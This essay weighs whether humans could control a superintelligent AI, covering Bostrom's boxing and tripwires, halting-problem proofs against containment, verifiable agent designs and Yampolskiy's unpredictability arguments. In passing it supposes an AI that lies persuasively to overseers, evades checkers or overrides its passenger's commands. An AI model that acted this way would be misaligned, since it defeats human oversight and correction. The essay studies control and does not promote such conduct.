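# Whether humans could control a superintelligent AI, and the comparison with trusting an aeroplane

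## What it means to control a system more intelligent than its users

Some researchers think people could never control a superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms the best humans in practically every field. A common answer is that early aircraft were unreliable too, but people now trust airliners with their lives. People who say this usually add that engineers can find a way to control a superintelligence, and show that their method works, before anything important depends on it.

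The two sides often mean different things by the same words. Control is the ability of people to direct, correct, limit or stop a system, even when it would otherwise act differently. People do not control a machine that happens to do what they want if they could not stop it from doing something else. Alignment is the degree to which a system's aims and behaviour match what its designers or users intend. A prison controls inmates whose aims are nothing like the warden's, while a loyal friend may share all your aims without taking orders from you. In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system performs as required for a stated time or number of uses under stated conditions. An engine can be reliable or unreliable, but alignment does not apply to it because it has no aims.

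Alignment also has a formal version. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and the best-known defender of the view that control is impossible, collected dozens of definitions of the problem, and Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, reproduces one by a writer named Worley. Suppose that a human H and a machine A each give every option in a set X a number, with higher numbers for better options. Then A is aligned with H over X if, for all x and y in X,

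U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

The condition requires that whenever the human ranks y at least as high as x, the machine does too. It covers only the options in X, so a machine that agrees with people on every case they have tried may still disagree on others. It is also weak, because a machine that is indifferent between all options satisfies it. Worley also requires the human, H, to know enough about the machine, A, to believe that A shares H's values. Without that knowledge, a machine's owners could have no good reason to trust it even if it met the condition.

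Yampolskiy defines the control problem as the question of how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. This requires control, safety and usefulness together. A machine that is never switched on would be controlled and safe, but not useful. He considers only the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves its own design. The opposite extreme is a program that plays tic-tac-toe, which a person can check at the level of its source code and control completely. He chose the hardest case because a solution to it would also cover the easier ones. Failure in the hardest case would not mean that control fails in easier cases, which he leaves to future work.

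### Three claims that people run together

Someone who calls superintelligence uncontrollable may mean that nobody can guarantee control, that present methods are unlikely to achieve it, or that no method ever could. These claims need very different evidence.

The claim that control cannot be guaranteed means only that the risk of losing control never reaches zero. Airliners carry no such guarantee either, and people board them because the failure rate is very low. The claim becomes alarming when Yampolskiy adds that the best anyone can hope for is "Safer AI", never AI that is 100% safe, and that partial safety is not enough where human existence is at stake. The premise that any residual risk is too much is much more contestable than the claim itself, because a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe and a one-in-ten chance both fall short of a guarantee, and hardly anyone would treat them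 alike.

The claim about present methods is a forecast, and it can go out of date. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger, distinguished between calling something "impossible" because of a mathematical proof from stated axioms and calling it "impossible" to mean "I can't see any way to do that." He said he had only ever meant the latter. In passages that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky thought it more likely that the problem was solvable but that nobody would solve it in time. Given 200 years and no penalty for failure, he would have felt relaxed about it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, drew a more hopeful lesson from the lack of a solution. He wrote that clean algorithmic problems are usually either solved within ten years or proved impossible, and that early failures are little evidence of difficulty unless they produce a proof. Another writer, Baumann, put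 the chance of successfully aligning a system with its operators, in a narrow sense, at about 90%, or about 80% after allowing for the views of more pessimistic people. These figures are personal judgements and are not based on measurement.

The claim that no method could ever work covers every design that anyone will ever think of. Yudkowsky compared it to the claim that nobody can build a heavier-than-air flying machine, which a single working example is enough to refute. Aircraft are a fair reply to this claim but a poor one to the forecast about present methods, because somebody eventually building a flying machine is little evidence of whether a particular design will fly next year.

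In *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a short version of his argument in Daily Philosophy, Yampolskiy first says that AI could never be *fully* controlled. Some paragraphs later, he says that no version of human control over AI is achievable. This second claim is stronger, and a reader can accept the first without accepting it.

### Limiting what a system can do, or shaping what it wants

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the possible methods of control into two kinds. Capability control limits what the system can do, while motivation selection shapes its goals so that it would not cause harm even if it could.

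*Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists the main ways of limiting capability and their weaknesses. Boxing is a form of containment, which means preventing a system from acting harmfully on the world, whatever its aims. But a system has to interact with the world to be useful, and small channels are hard to close. Stunting means limiting the system's abilities or the information it receives, but a strong AI may infer a great deal from very little. Incentive methods give the system reasons to cooperate. For instance, designers could discount future rewards so steeply that a long-term plot is never worth the short-term risk of detection. With tripwires, people test the system without its knowledge, perhaps using bait that only a dangerous system would take, and shut it down if it crosses some line.

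All of these methods make a system less useful, and according to the guide, boxing, stunting and tripwires mostly just delay the problem. A careful developer who restrains a system could lose the lead to a careless one who doesn't. However, the guide also says a restrained AI might be nearly as useful as a trustworthy one, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation.

Some readers of Bostrom thought he had made the problem too hard. Brian Clegg, in a review that *Superintelligence 13* excerpts, wanted more attention to pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, called control an engineering problem and said that people who dislike an AI's decisions will change its algorithms, just as they correct other mistakes. Clegg's remedy works if people realise in time that they should cut the power and if the system runs only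 where they can do so. Kelly's works if people can still correct the AI after each mistake. These conditions hold for most machines built so far, which is probably why both remedies sound like common sense.

By shaping a system's goals, designers could, in principle, avoid having to contain a system that is trying to escape. The most direct way is to work out what people value and write it into the program. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom Yampolskiy quotes, preferred to have machines learn human values from the vast written and filmed record of what people do and how others react. Everitt and Hutter, also quoted there, thought that controlling a much more intelligent system might be nearly impossible if it was trying to escape, but pointed out that its designers choose its goals. This approach aims at alignment and provides no control, so if designers rely on it alone and get the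 goals wrong, they have no other safeguard.

Bostrom thought that either kind of method had to be in place before a system became superintelligent. After that, according to a commentary from IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the AI could have a decisive strategic advantage and people might be unable to constrain it at all. So he agreed about the order with people who say "establish control first", but he disagreed about what would count as having established it, because he did not think developers could rely on watching a system's behaviour.

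### Telling a car to stop

Yampolskiy illustrates the degrees of control with four ways a self-driving car could respond when its passenger calls out "Please stop the car!" The right-hand column below shows what control each response leaves the passenger.

| Kind of control | What the car does | What the passenger still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway | Whether, when and where to stop |
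| Implicit | Stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder | Whether to stop, and roughly when |
| Aligned | Works out that the passenger probably wants a restroom and pulls in at the next rest stop | The purpose, if the car has guessed it correctly |
| Delegated | Waits for no command and stops at a gym, because a workout would do the passenger good | Nothing |

The passenger first gives up control over exactly where and when the car stops, then over how it interprets the command, and finally over whether it stops at all. Yampolskiy says that in this last case, delegated control, the AI is in control, however kindly it behaves. He considers literal obedience unsafe too, because the car would also obey a foolish or malicious order. In his view, the two positions in between trade safety against control and guarantee neither.

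The example illustrates who interprets a command better than it illustrates control, because the passenger speaks only once. Suppose the car heads for the rest stop and the passenger says, "No, here, now." If the car then pulls over, the passenger has kept the ability to correct it, and most people would say they were still in charge of an aligned car. If it drives on, the passenger was not in charge, even if the rest stop was the better idea. Yampolskiy also raises the related problem of whose commands count, which the scale leaves out. He writes that if any random user can control the AI, then you do not. The same problem applies to the car, which involves an owner, a manufacturer and other people on the road as well as a passenger.

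### From Turing to the present

People have worried about controlling intelligent machines for about as long as electronic computers have existed. In a 1951 passage quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Alan Turing considered the possibility that machines might come to think more intelligently than people. He allowed that people might keep such machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but he did not find this very comforting, since humans would still feel greatly humbled as a species.

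Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, explained why the off switch might fail. His argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) does not require a superintelligence, only a machine that is faster than people. He rejected the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what its makers put in, citing programs that learned checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, clearly outplayed the people who had programmed them. He granted that people can perhaps understand any machine they build eventually, but argued that they may not understand it until long after it has finished its task.

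Wiener also argued that people must know when to intervene as well as be able to. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signals about his body's position. People might likewise have a working switch and not know until too late that they should use it. His everyday example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener anticipated both halves of Bostrom's division, since he also concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire.

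Wiener came closest to calling control impossible when he compared machines with slaves. He argued that an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. However, a slave has his own aims before anyone enslaves him, while a machine gets its aims, at least at first, from the people who build it. Whether it gets the aims they intended is again the question of alignment.

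The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of runaway improvement. An "ultraintelligent machine" would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design better machines, which could design better ones still, in an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that Connolly, Althaus and Skipper include when they quote the passage in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. The condition is circular, because a machine that will honestly explain how to control it is already largely under control. Despite the danger, Good (1965) held in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that human survival depended on building one early, though he declined to guess what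 principles its successors would use.

Good also thought someone would probably build the machine in the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's page of quotations from him. That forecast failed, and people still disagree about the date. In late 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that what people did over the next year would have great consequences, as the news site Common Dreams reported. He expected that coming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human ability. Common Dreams interpreted his post as a response to an Anthropic mathematician's claim, still unverified, to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's Claude model. Wang runs a laboratory with "Superintelligence" in its name and has an obvious interest in being believed, although he was using the claim to argue that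 the industry should change course. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave Congress "maybe a year" to act, which is a deadline for legislators rather than a prediction of when superintelligence will exist. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, by contrast, saw no risk that superintelligence was coming and thought the danger lay in the people who own the technology.

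## The proof that no program can check every AI for harm

The claim that no method could ever control a superintelligence needs something like a mathematical proof, because experience covers only the methods people have tried. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues offered one in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), based on a 1930s result about what computers can and cannot work out. Their journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), has the same proof but a more careful claim. They changed "containment" to "total containment" when describing what is impossible, and added a paragraph on approximate solutions.

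### Programs that may never stop

A Turing machine is a simplified computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape of symbols and a finite list of rules. At each step it reads one symbol, and the rules determine what it writes in that place, which way it moves along the tape and which state it enters next. Computer scientists generally accept that anything a computer can calculate, some Turing machine can calculate too. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of it, much as a laptop can run whatever program you install.

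The halting problem is to work out whether a given program will finish or run forever on a given input. Running the program answers this only if it stops, because a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The safe stays shut forever only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, but someone would have to prove the conjecture to certify the program, and nobody has.

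Turing proved that the halting problem is undecidable, which means that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop on that input. Suppose a program Halt(T, I) could always determine whether program T stops on input I. A programmer could then use Halt to write another program, Contrary, which takes the code of any program and checks whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. Contrary loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When Contrary is run on its own code, it therefore loops if Halt predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halt predicts that it will loop. Halt is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. Many individual cases are still easy to decide, such as a program that only prints "hello" and then stops.

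### From stopping to harming

Alfonseca and colleagues start from a generous assumption. They suppose that people have confined a superintelligence perfectly and that experts can examine it at leisure before deciding whether to let it out. Could the experts verify that it is harmless? The authors call the AI's program R and everything it receives from the world D, and define two functions:

- Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans, and FALSE otherwise.
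- Control(R, D) uses Harm(R, D) to decide whether to allow the run. It blocks the run if the answer is TRUE and allows it if the answer is FALSE.

Harm, the program that checks an AI program R, must not hurt anyone while it works, so it has to establish what R would do before R can act on the world. The proof then constructs HaltHarm(T, I), a two-line program that is hard to judge. The first line runs Turing machine T on input I, and the second runs HarmHumans(), a procedure that harms people and takes a finite time. T has no connection to the outside world, so only the second line can hurt anyone, and the computer reaches it only if the first line finishes.

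The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose that Harm exists, always finishes and is always right, for any program and any input.
2. Choose any Turing machine T and input I, and give Harm the program HaltHarm with (T, I) as its input.
3. Harm returns TRUE exactly when HaltHarm(T, I) harms humans, which happens exactly when T stops on I.
4. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm cannot exist.

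These steps don't require R to be intelligent. HaltHarm is two lines long, and its first line could be a search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture.

The authors apply the proof to superintelligence by adding a premise, Assumption 2. R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, D must include all the inputs that a universal Turing machine can run, and R's language must contain at least one operation that harms humans. A superintelligence could then run HaltHarm, so they conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem. The requirement about universal machines is easy to accept, since ordinary programming languages can already express any computation. The requirement about a harmful operation is more open to dispute, because a designer could try to build a system that can carry out any calculation but has no way to turn the results into certain actions.

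Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result well beyond harm. If some programs have a particular behavioural property and others lack it, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has that property. Harming humans is one such property, and accepting exactly one password is another. The theorem covers what programs do, not how they are written. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that it is easy to check whether a machine's description has at most 100 states.

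Alfonseca and colleagues also apply Rice's theorem to the property of being superintelligent, and infer that people may not know when a superintelligence has arrived. This inference is weak, because the same theorem implies that no program can determine for every program whether it plays good chess, yet people find good chess programs by playing against them.

### What the proof leaves open

The theorem rules out a method that works on every possible program, but developers choose which programs to build. An engineer who wants to be sure that a lift never opens its doors between floors can write a controller simple enough to check. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification, the use of mathematical techniques to prove that a program meets its specification, has worked in safety-critical applications such as train scheduling. But it works only on very restricted programs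 and inputs. They think a superintelligence could not be so restricted, because it would need a fully general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input in order to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. They may be right, but this is a judgement about what a useful system needs and is not part of the proof.

The theorem also applies to everyday software. The paper concedes that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, yet people are confident for all practical purposes that it won't. It says it is not obvious that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, especially since learning systems adapt in ways that are hard to anticipate, and that computability theory cannot settle the question. The theorem therefore gives no more reason to fear a superintelligence than to fear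 a phone app. Any reason to treat them differently must come from elsewhere, such as the system's abilities and goals.

"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" also compares the problem to recognising "busy beavers". A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts with a blank tape and, before stopping, leaves as many marks on it as any machine with the same number of states can. The best five-state machine then known ran for 47,176,870 steps, and no one had been able to prove that about 40 others never stop. The paper argues that if machines this small are so hard to analyse, a superintelligence with an enormous number of states must be harder. However, size is a poor guide to difficulty. A million-line program with no loops is certain to stop, but no one knows whether the short program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture ever will.

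They conclude that the best achievable error rate in practice is arbitrarily small but never zero. That does not follow if the checker is allowed to reject safe programs. A checker could approve a program only if it has a proof that the program is safe, and reject everything else. It would never approve a harmful program, but it would also reject safe programs that it could not prove safe. At the extreme, a checker that rejects everything makes no dangerous mistakes but is useless. Undecidability guarantees that some safe programs will be rejected, but it does not guarantee that anyone would have wanted to use them.

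For any list of rules that never approves an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program of about the same length that the rules fail to approve. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rules certified it, it would find the certificate and open the safe, and the rules would have approved an unsafe program. So they can never certify it, and it searches forever, which makes it safe but useless. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reaches a related result, that no fixed formal verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy once the cases are complex enough.

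Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that troublesome cases were rare, although they are easy to construct on purpose. Their rarity is reassuring about accidents but much less so about a superintelligence, which, unlike a random program, might try to get past a checker.

HarmHumans() is also artificial because it treats harm as a single labelled operation. If harm were like that, a gatekeeper wouldn't need to predict what a program would do. It could run the program in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and block the operation whenever it came up. Real harm has no such label, since an email can deliver a birthday greeting or a blackmail threat. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) instead counts a program as dangerous if it behaves in the same way as a known dangerous program, even if the code is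 different. By Rice's theorem, no filter can block exactly those programs, but one could still block them all by blocking some safe programs too.

### Building systems that can be checked

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts the impossibility proof and argues that, if nobody can check an arbitrary AI, designers should build only AIs whose architecture guarantees alignment. The 2025 version, published in *Scientific Reports*, claims in its title that machines that halt "resolve" the undecidability of alignment, which is a stronger claim than the argument supports.

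Their proposals use a judge function, J(i, o), a program that takes an input i and an output o and returns 1 if the output is acceptable and 0 if it is not. They start with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and operations that provably preserve it. Designers can combine these into an unlimited number of different systems, all of which have the property. For example, a neural network layer always halts because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic, so any finite stack of layers also halts. For a property like harmlessness, designers would first have to find suitable components and operations, which is much harder than stacking layers.

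If a system is sure to halt and its input has a fixed length of L bits, the question is decidable, because people can in principle run the system on all 2^L possible inputs and use J to judge each result. But the number of inputs doubles with each extra bit. A message of 35 characters, at eight bits each, has 280 bits, so there are about 2 × 10^84 possible messages of that length. Melo and colleagues call this approach intractable. As a shortcut for some networks, they suggest going through the regions of input on which the network behaves linearly, instead of each individual input.

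Their more practical proposal is a filter. J checks each output before it leaves the system, and if J rejects it, the system returns a harmless substitute that J accepts. J therefore accepts every final output, whatever happened inside the model. For instance, a network that estimates how likely a picture is to show a cat might return 1.3, which cannot be a probability. Forcing every result into the range from 0 to 1 prevents that error for every possible picture, and nobody has to understand the network to be sure of this. The filter takes extra computing time, and the substitute outputs may make the system less accurate.

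Melo and colleagues say that defining J is the main difficulty in a practical application. If J is mistaken, the filter guarantees only that the system meets the wrong standard, and they note that the same technique can produce a provably misaligned system. J is one line of code for a cat detector, but for a system that designs drugs it would have to account for what the drugs do to people.

Unlike Harm, J judges an output that already exists, so it does not have to predict whether the model will ever finish. This advantage disappears if the output is itself a program that someone will run. J must then decide what an arbitrary program will do, and Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no program can do this in every case.

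### Putting the model in a loop

A language model writes its answer one piece at a time until it produces an end marker, which in principle might never happen. Developers solve this by cutting the model off after a fixed number of steps, so each answer always finishes and a filter can check it. However, an AI agent runs the model repeatedly. The model chooses an action, a computer carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. Melo and colleagues point out that this loop may never stop, even though each run of the model does. Their filter also checks only one answer at a time, so it may approve every step of a plan that it would reject as a whole.

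Franco and Gershenson prove that the loop can make safety undecidable even when the model is extremely simple. Their example is an agent they call a relay, which sends the user's input to a harmless program p and, if p returns a result, runs a dangerous program q. Anyone can read and understand all the relay's instructions. Yet it runs q exactly when p halts, so for a suitable choice of p, no algorithm can tell for every input whether the agent will be safe. This is the same problem as HaltHarm, except that the difficulty lies in the AI's tools instead of the AI itself. A simple, fixed model therefore doesn't guarantee that safety is decidable if the model can start other programs without limit. A cautious checker could still handle this particular relay by rejecting any agent whose instructions mention q.

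Melo and colleagues recommend a limit on the whole agent, for example a counter that forces it into a final state after a set number of steps. They want the limit to be low enough for analysis to be feasible, and suggest something like 2^80 steps and about 32 final states, few enough for specialists to examine each one. The step limit is still generous, since a processor performing a billion steps a second would take about 38 million years to reach it. They also make clear that forcing an agent to halt does not make it aligned, but only makes it possible in principle for a program to decide whether it is.

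Franco and Gershenson agree that safety becomes decidable once there are limits on the agent's context, the values it handles and its running time. But they show that the problem is then PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Nobody knows a fast general method for any of these problems. They also show that agents that are provably safe on their own can be unsafe in a group. This doesn't rule out building a system from parts proven to have a property, because Melo and colleagues allow only ways of combining parts that provably preserve that property, and letting two agents talk to each other may not be one of them.

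### Possible in principle, too slow in practice

Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking the halting problem does not apply to them. A machine with m bits of memory can be in at most 2^m states, so if it has not done anything forbidden after 2^m steps, it has started repeating itself and will never do anything forbidden.

A gatekeeper can find out whether a program will open the safe within T steps by running it in a sandbox for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper can always get the answer much faster by reading the code. His argument uses a program that runs the gatekeeper's checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes early, the program has time to do this, and the prediction is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore spend about as long on this program as the program would take to run. For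 a machine with m bits of memory, that can mean on the order of 2^m steps, and the checker also needs roughly as much memory as the machine it is checking. A faster checker must sometimes decline to answer or make mistakes.

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) proves similar results for the networks used in AI. It considers the problem of checking whether a system satisfies an alignment property on all possible inputs. For feedforward networks, in which data passes once from input to output, the problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general solution. For architectures that can carry out any computation, it is undecidable. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), Agarwal also shows that a finite number of observations cannot generally certify a property over an unlimited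 range of inputs. Großmann believes that alignment is not solvable, but he warns that these worst-case results do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

Yao (2025) is much less restrained in *The Alignment Trap*. His result on verification assumes that a system is flexible enough to represent any yes-or-no function on a set of inputs, and that "safe" means safe on every possible input. Under these conditions, he finds that checking safety is coNP-complete. One harmful input is enough to show that a system is unsafe, and is easy to confirm once found, but showing that no such input exists may require an enormous search. He translates a problem already known to be this hard, whether a logical formula is true for all values of its variables, into a question about whether a system is safe.

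Yao says that the result holds even if people tolerate some error, but the tolerance he means is below 2^-m. If inputs are m bits long and equally likely, a single bad input produces an error rate of 2^-m, so a lower tolerance allows no bad inputs at all. He justifies this strictness by arguing that people accept less risk as the possible damage grows, so the permitted error approaches zero as a system's capability grows without limit. The permitted error is still above zero for any actual system, however capable.

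Yao then calls safe machine learning a logical contradiction. People use machine learning, he argues, because they cannot list all the rules for good behaviour, but they could make it safe only with examples drawn from such a list. The cat detector is a counterexample for at least one rule. Its designer built in a limit that keeps its output between 0 and 1 for every picture, without having to supply examples of every case. Yao ends by proposing new safety methods as one possible way forward, alongside limiting capability and accepting some risk, and that proposal would make little sense if safe machine learning were a contradiction.

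### Systems that rewrite themselves and systems that check each other

An AI may change after people have verified it. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a function Φ that takes a program and produces its next version. He proves that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether Φ will change its safety status. The proof assumes that the effect of Φ depends only on what a program does and not on how it is written, that a program which never produces any output counts as unsafe and stays unsafe under Φ, and that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe. It applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same safety status.

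He concludes that even when people know the current version is safe, no algorithm can tell them whether the next one will be. His proof does not establish this. An unsafe program that stays unsafe also counts as keeping its status, so sorting programs by whether they keep their status may be impossible merely because nobody can tell which ones are safe now. In his own example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and Φ removes all its answers except possibly one. Every safe program then becomes unsafe, so anyone who knows that the current version is safe can predict that the next one will be unsafe.

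A better example would support his conclusion for some kinds of self-modification. Suppose the current version harmlessly prints a number, and Φ turns it into a program that runs the Turing machine with that number and then does something harmful. The new version is dangerous only if that Turing machine stops, and no algorithm can predict in every case whether it will. But nobody has to permit such changes. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply if designers allow only a small, fixed set of modifications, which would limit the system's capacity for self-improvement. Designers could also stop the system after each change and check it again. He agrees that a single fixed, finite system can always be checked in principle, although the check may take far too long.

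He also replies to Melo and colleagues. He says that checking one finite machine may be possible, but that no algorithm can decide whether a property holds on all possible finite machines, a result the mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. This would be a serious problem if a system might turn itself into any of those machines. But Melo and colleagues propose to guarantee the safety of only the systems they construct, so the result is not much of a problem for them if those systems stay as they were built.

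Gumbau Mezquita argues that having one AI supervise another does not solve the verification problem, because a supervisor able to assess everything a general AI might do must itself be a general AI, with the same problem. However many supervisors are added, the one at the top remains unchecked. A weaker supervisor would be easier to verify, but it would observe only part of the behaviour of the system below it and could miss a violation in the rest.

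The theorem about this tower assumes that every supervisor can modify itself in ways that may break its own safety, but people could prevent a supervisor from modifying itself. A supervisor also doesn't have to work out everything about the system below it if that system has to supply a proof that its next action is safe. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, and a small program can do it. Gumbau Mezquita grants that such a checker could stay fast, but the AI would then be unable to take safe actions whose proofs were too long or too hard to find. People would still have to trust the checker, although a short, unchanging program is much easier to trust than a second superintelligence.

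### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

What the theorems exclude also depends on the rule that a checker is supposed to enforce. Pérez-Acle compares rules for a program that may run forever with the same rules applied to a limited number of steps, T:

| Rule | Can a checker eventually confirm every violation? | Can it eventually confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
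| Never let the published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these rules, applied only to the first T steps | Yes | Yes, but in the worst case it takes about as long as running the program |

A checker that keeps watching a program will catch a forbidden operation when it happens. Detecting whether the program leaks a secret is harder, because the checker has to compare what the program publishes for two different values of the secret. Outputs that match so far may differ later, and if one falls behind, the checker cannot tell whether it has stopped for good or is only slow. Watching also cannot confirm that a program that has not yet answered a request never will.

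Detecting every violation helps little if the first one is catastrophic, unless the gatekeeper can block the operation before it takes effect. According to the theorems, no checker that approves programs in advance can handle every program, always give an answer and never be wrong.

A useful gatekeeper does not need to judge every program correctly, because it can either allow or refuse the harmless programs that nobody needs. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can do its job if there is a set of programs that includes everything it must allow, excludes everything it must refuse, and has a membership test that always finishes. The theorems therefore permit a dependable gatekeeper for a superintelligence if the work people want from the superintelligence fits inside such a set. Scheduling trains evidently fits, while Alfonseca and colleagues think that ending epidemics or poverty could not,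 though neither their paper nor the later papers have proved this.

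## The argument that a smarter system cannot be understood, predicted or controlled

The theorems about checking programs apply to a two-line program as much as to a superintelligence. Roman Yampolskiy's main argument depends instead on the gap in ability between people and the system they are trying to control. He developed it piece by piece, in papers and interviews. In a 2021 interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI*, he called his results a toolbox and granted that each one might not seem important by itself. He connected them by saying that people in meaningful control of a situation understand what is happening and why, and know what is likely to happen next. Put together, the argument has six steps:

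1. A superintelligence will make some decisions that nobody can explain both accurately and in a way that people can understand.
2. No person can predict all of its decisions.
3. People control a system only if they understand what it is doing and can predict what it will do.
4. People therefore cannot fully control a superintelligence.
5. Where a failure could end humanity, partial control is not enough.
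6. People therefore cannot safely control a superintelligence.

The first two steps say only that *some* decisions will be beyond people. Whether this threatens control depends on which decisions those are.

### What people can understand

*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the example of a lender's AI that uses 100 facts about each applicant. A list of all 100 facts and their weights in the network would be accurate, but the applicant would learn nothing from it. An explanation that names only the two most important facts is easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and could have changed the decision.

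He supports this with a counting argument from data compression. There are 2^N strings of N bits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. If a string of bits represents each decision together with the data and model behind it, some decisions will have no accurate explanation shorter than the full record.

However, most of the strings that resist compression have no pattern, and the decisions of a useful system do have patterns. An explanation of one decision also doesn't have to reproduce the whole system. Suppose the lender's AI refuses anyone with no income, whatever the other 99 facts are. "You have no income" is then a short and completely accurate explanation of that refusal. Other refusals will have no such explanation, which is all that Yampolskiy claims. He also considers an AI that makes only decisions it can explain, but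 rejects the idea because the AI would sometimes pass over the best decision, and doing so could itself be unsafe. That drawback doesn't make such an AI impossible, and some developers might accept it.

A person may be unable to follow even an accurate explanation. For Yampolskiy, the ideal explanation is a proof that the decision was right. For example, a proof could justify a chess program's decision to give up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. But proofs can be any length, and he thinks a superintelligence would have a harder time explaining some of its decisions to the smartest human than a scientist would have teaching quantum physics to a four-year-old raised by wolves.

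The chess example also suggests that people can sometimes verify a decision without understanding it. Suppose the opponent has three possible replies at each of the 11 turns before checkmate. The full proof then contains 3^11, or 177,147, lines of play. Nobody would read them all, but a simple program that knows only the rules of chess could check every one, and someone who would never have found the sacrifice could then be sure that it works. This requires an exact test of success, such as checkmate, and no such test exists for whether an economic policy is good for people. Without one, people have to rely on the AI's explanation, and Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could tailor believable lies to the limitations of the person hearing them.

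Yampolskiy points out that people are black boxes too. Most people can't explain how they recognise a face, and patients in split-brain experiments made up reasons for what they had just done. He takes this as a sign that every sufficiently complex intelligence is unexplainable. Yet people manage colleagues whose explanations are no better, so a missing explanation doesn't in itself mean a loss of control. Yampolskiy answered in the Future of Life Institute interview that a gap of five IQ points is no great problem, but that the difficulties grow with the gap.

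### Predicting a grandmaster

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) gives a short proof of the second step, that people cannot accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. If a person could predict them, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

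The proof rules out predicting every decision, but predicting most of them would not make a person as smart as the system. It also assumes the person has no help. Someone with a copy of the program and its inputs could run the copy to see what it does, although this may take as long as waiting for the original. Yampolskiy tends to exclude such help. When he compared humans with machines in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* (2024), he said he usually imagined a human with paper and pencil, without the internet or another AI.

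He accepts that people can predict a good deal about smarter systems. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know what it would play on each turn, but they knew that it would try to win, and it did. Similarly, a novice watching a grandmaster play a beginner cannot guess the next move but is quite sure who will win. Researchers call this Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. As a system becomes more intelligent, people become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the result.

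A team that hires a chess grandmaster doesn't need to know his moves, as long as it knows that he will try to win for the team, keep to the rules, and leave the board if withdrawn. A beginner playing against him can predict the winner just as well but has no control. Confidence about the result an AI system will produce therefore helps only if people want that result and can still interrupt the system if they change their minds.

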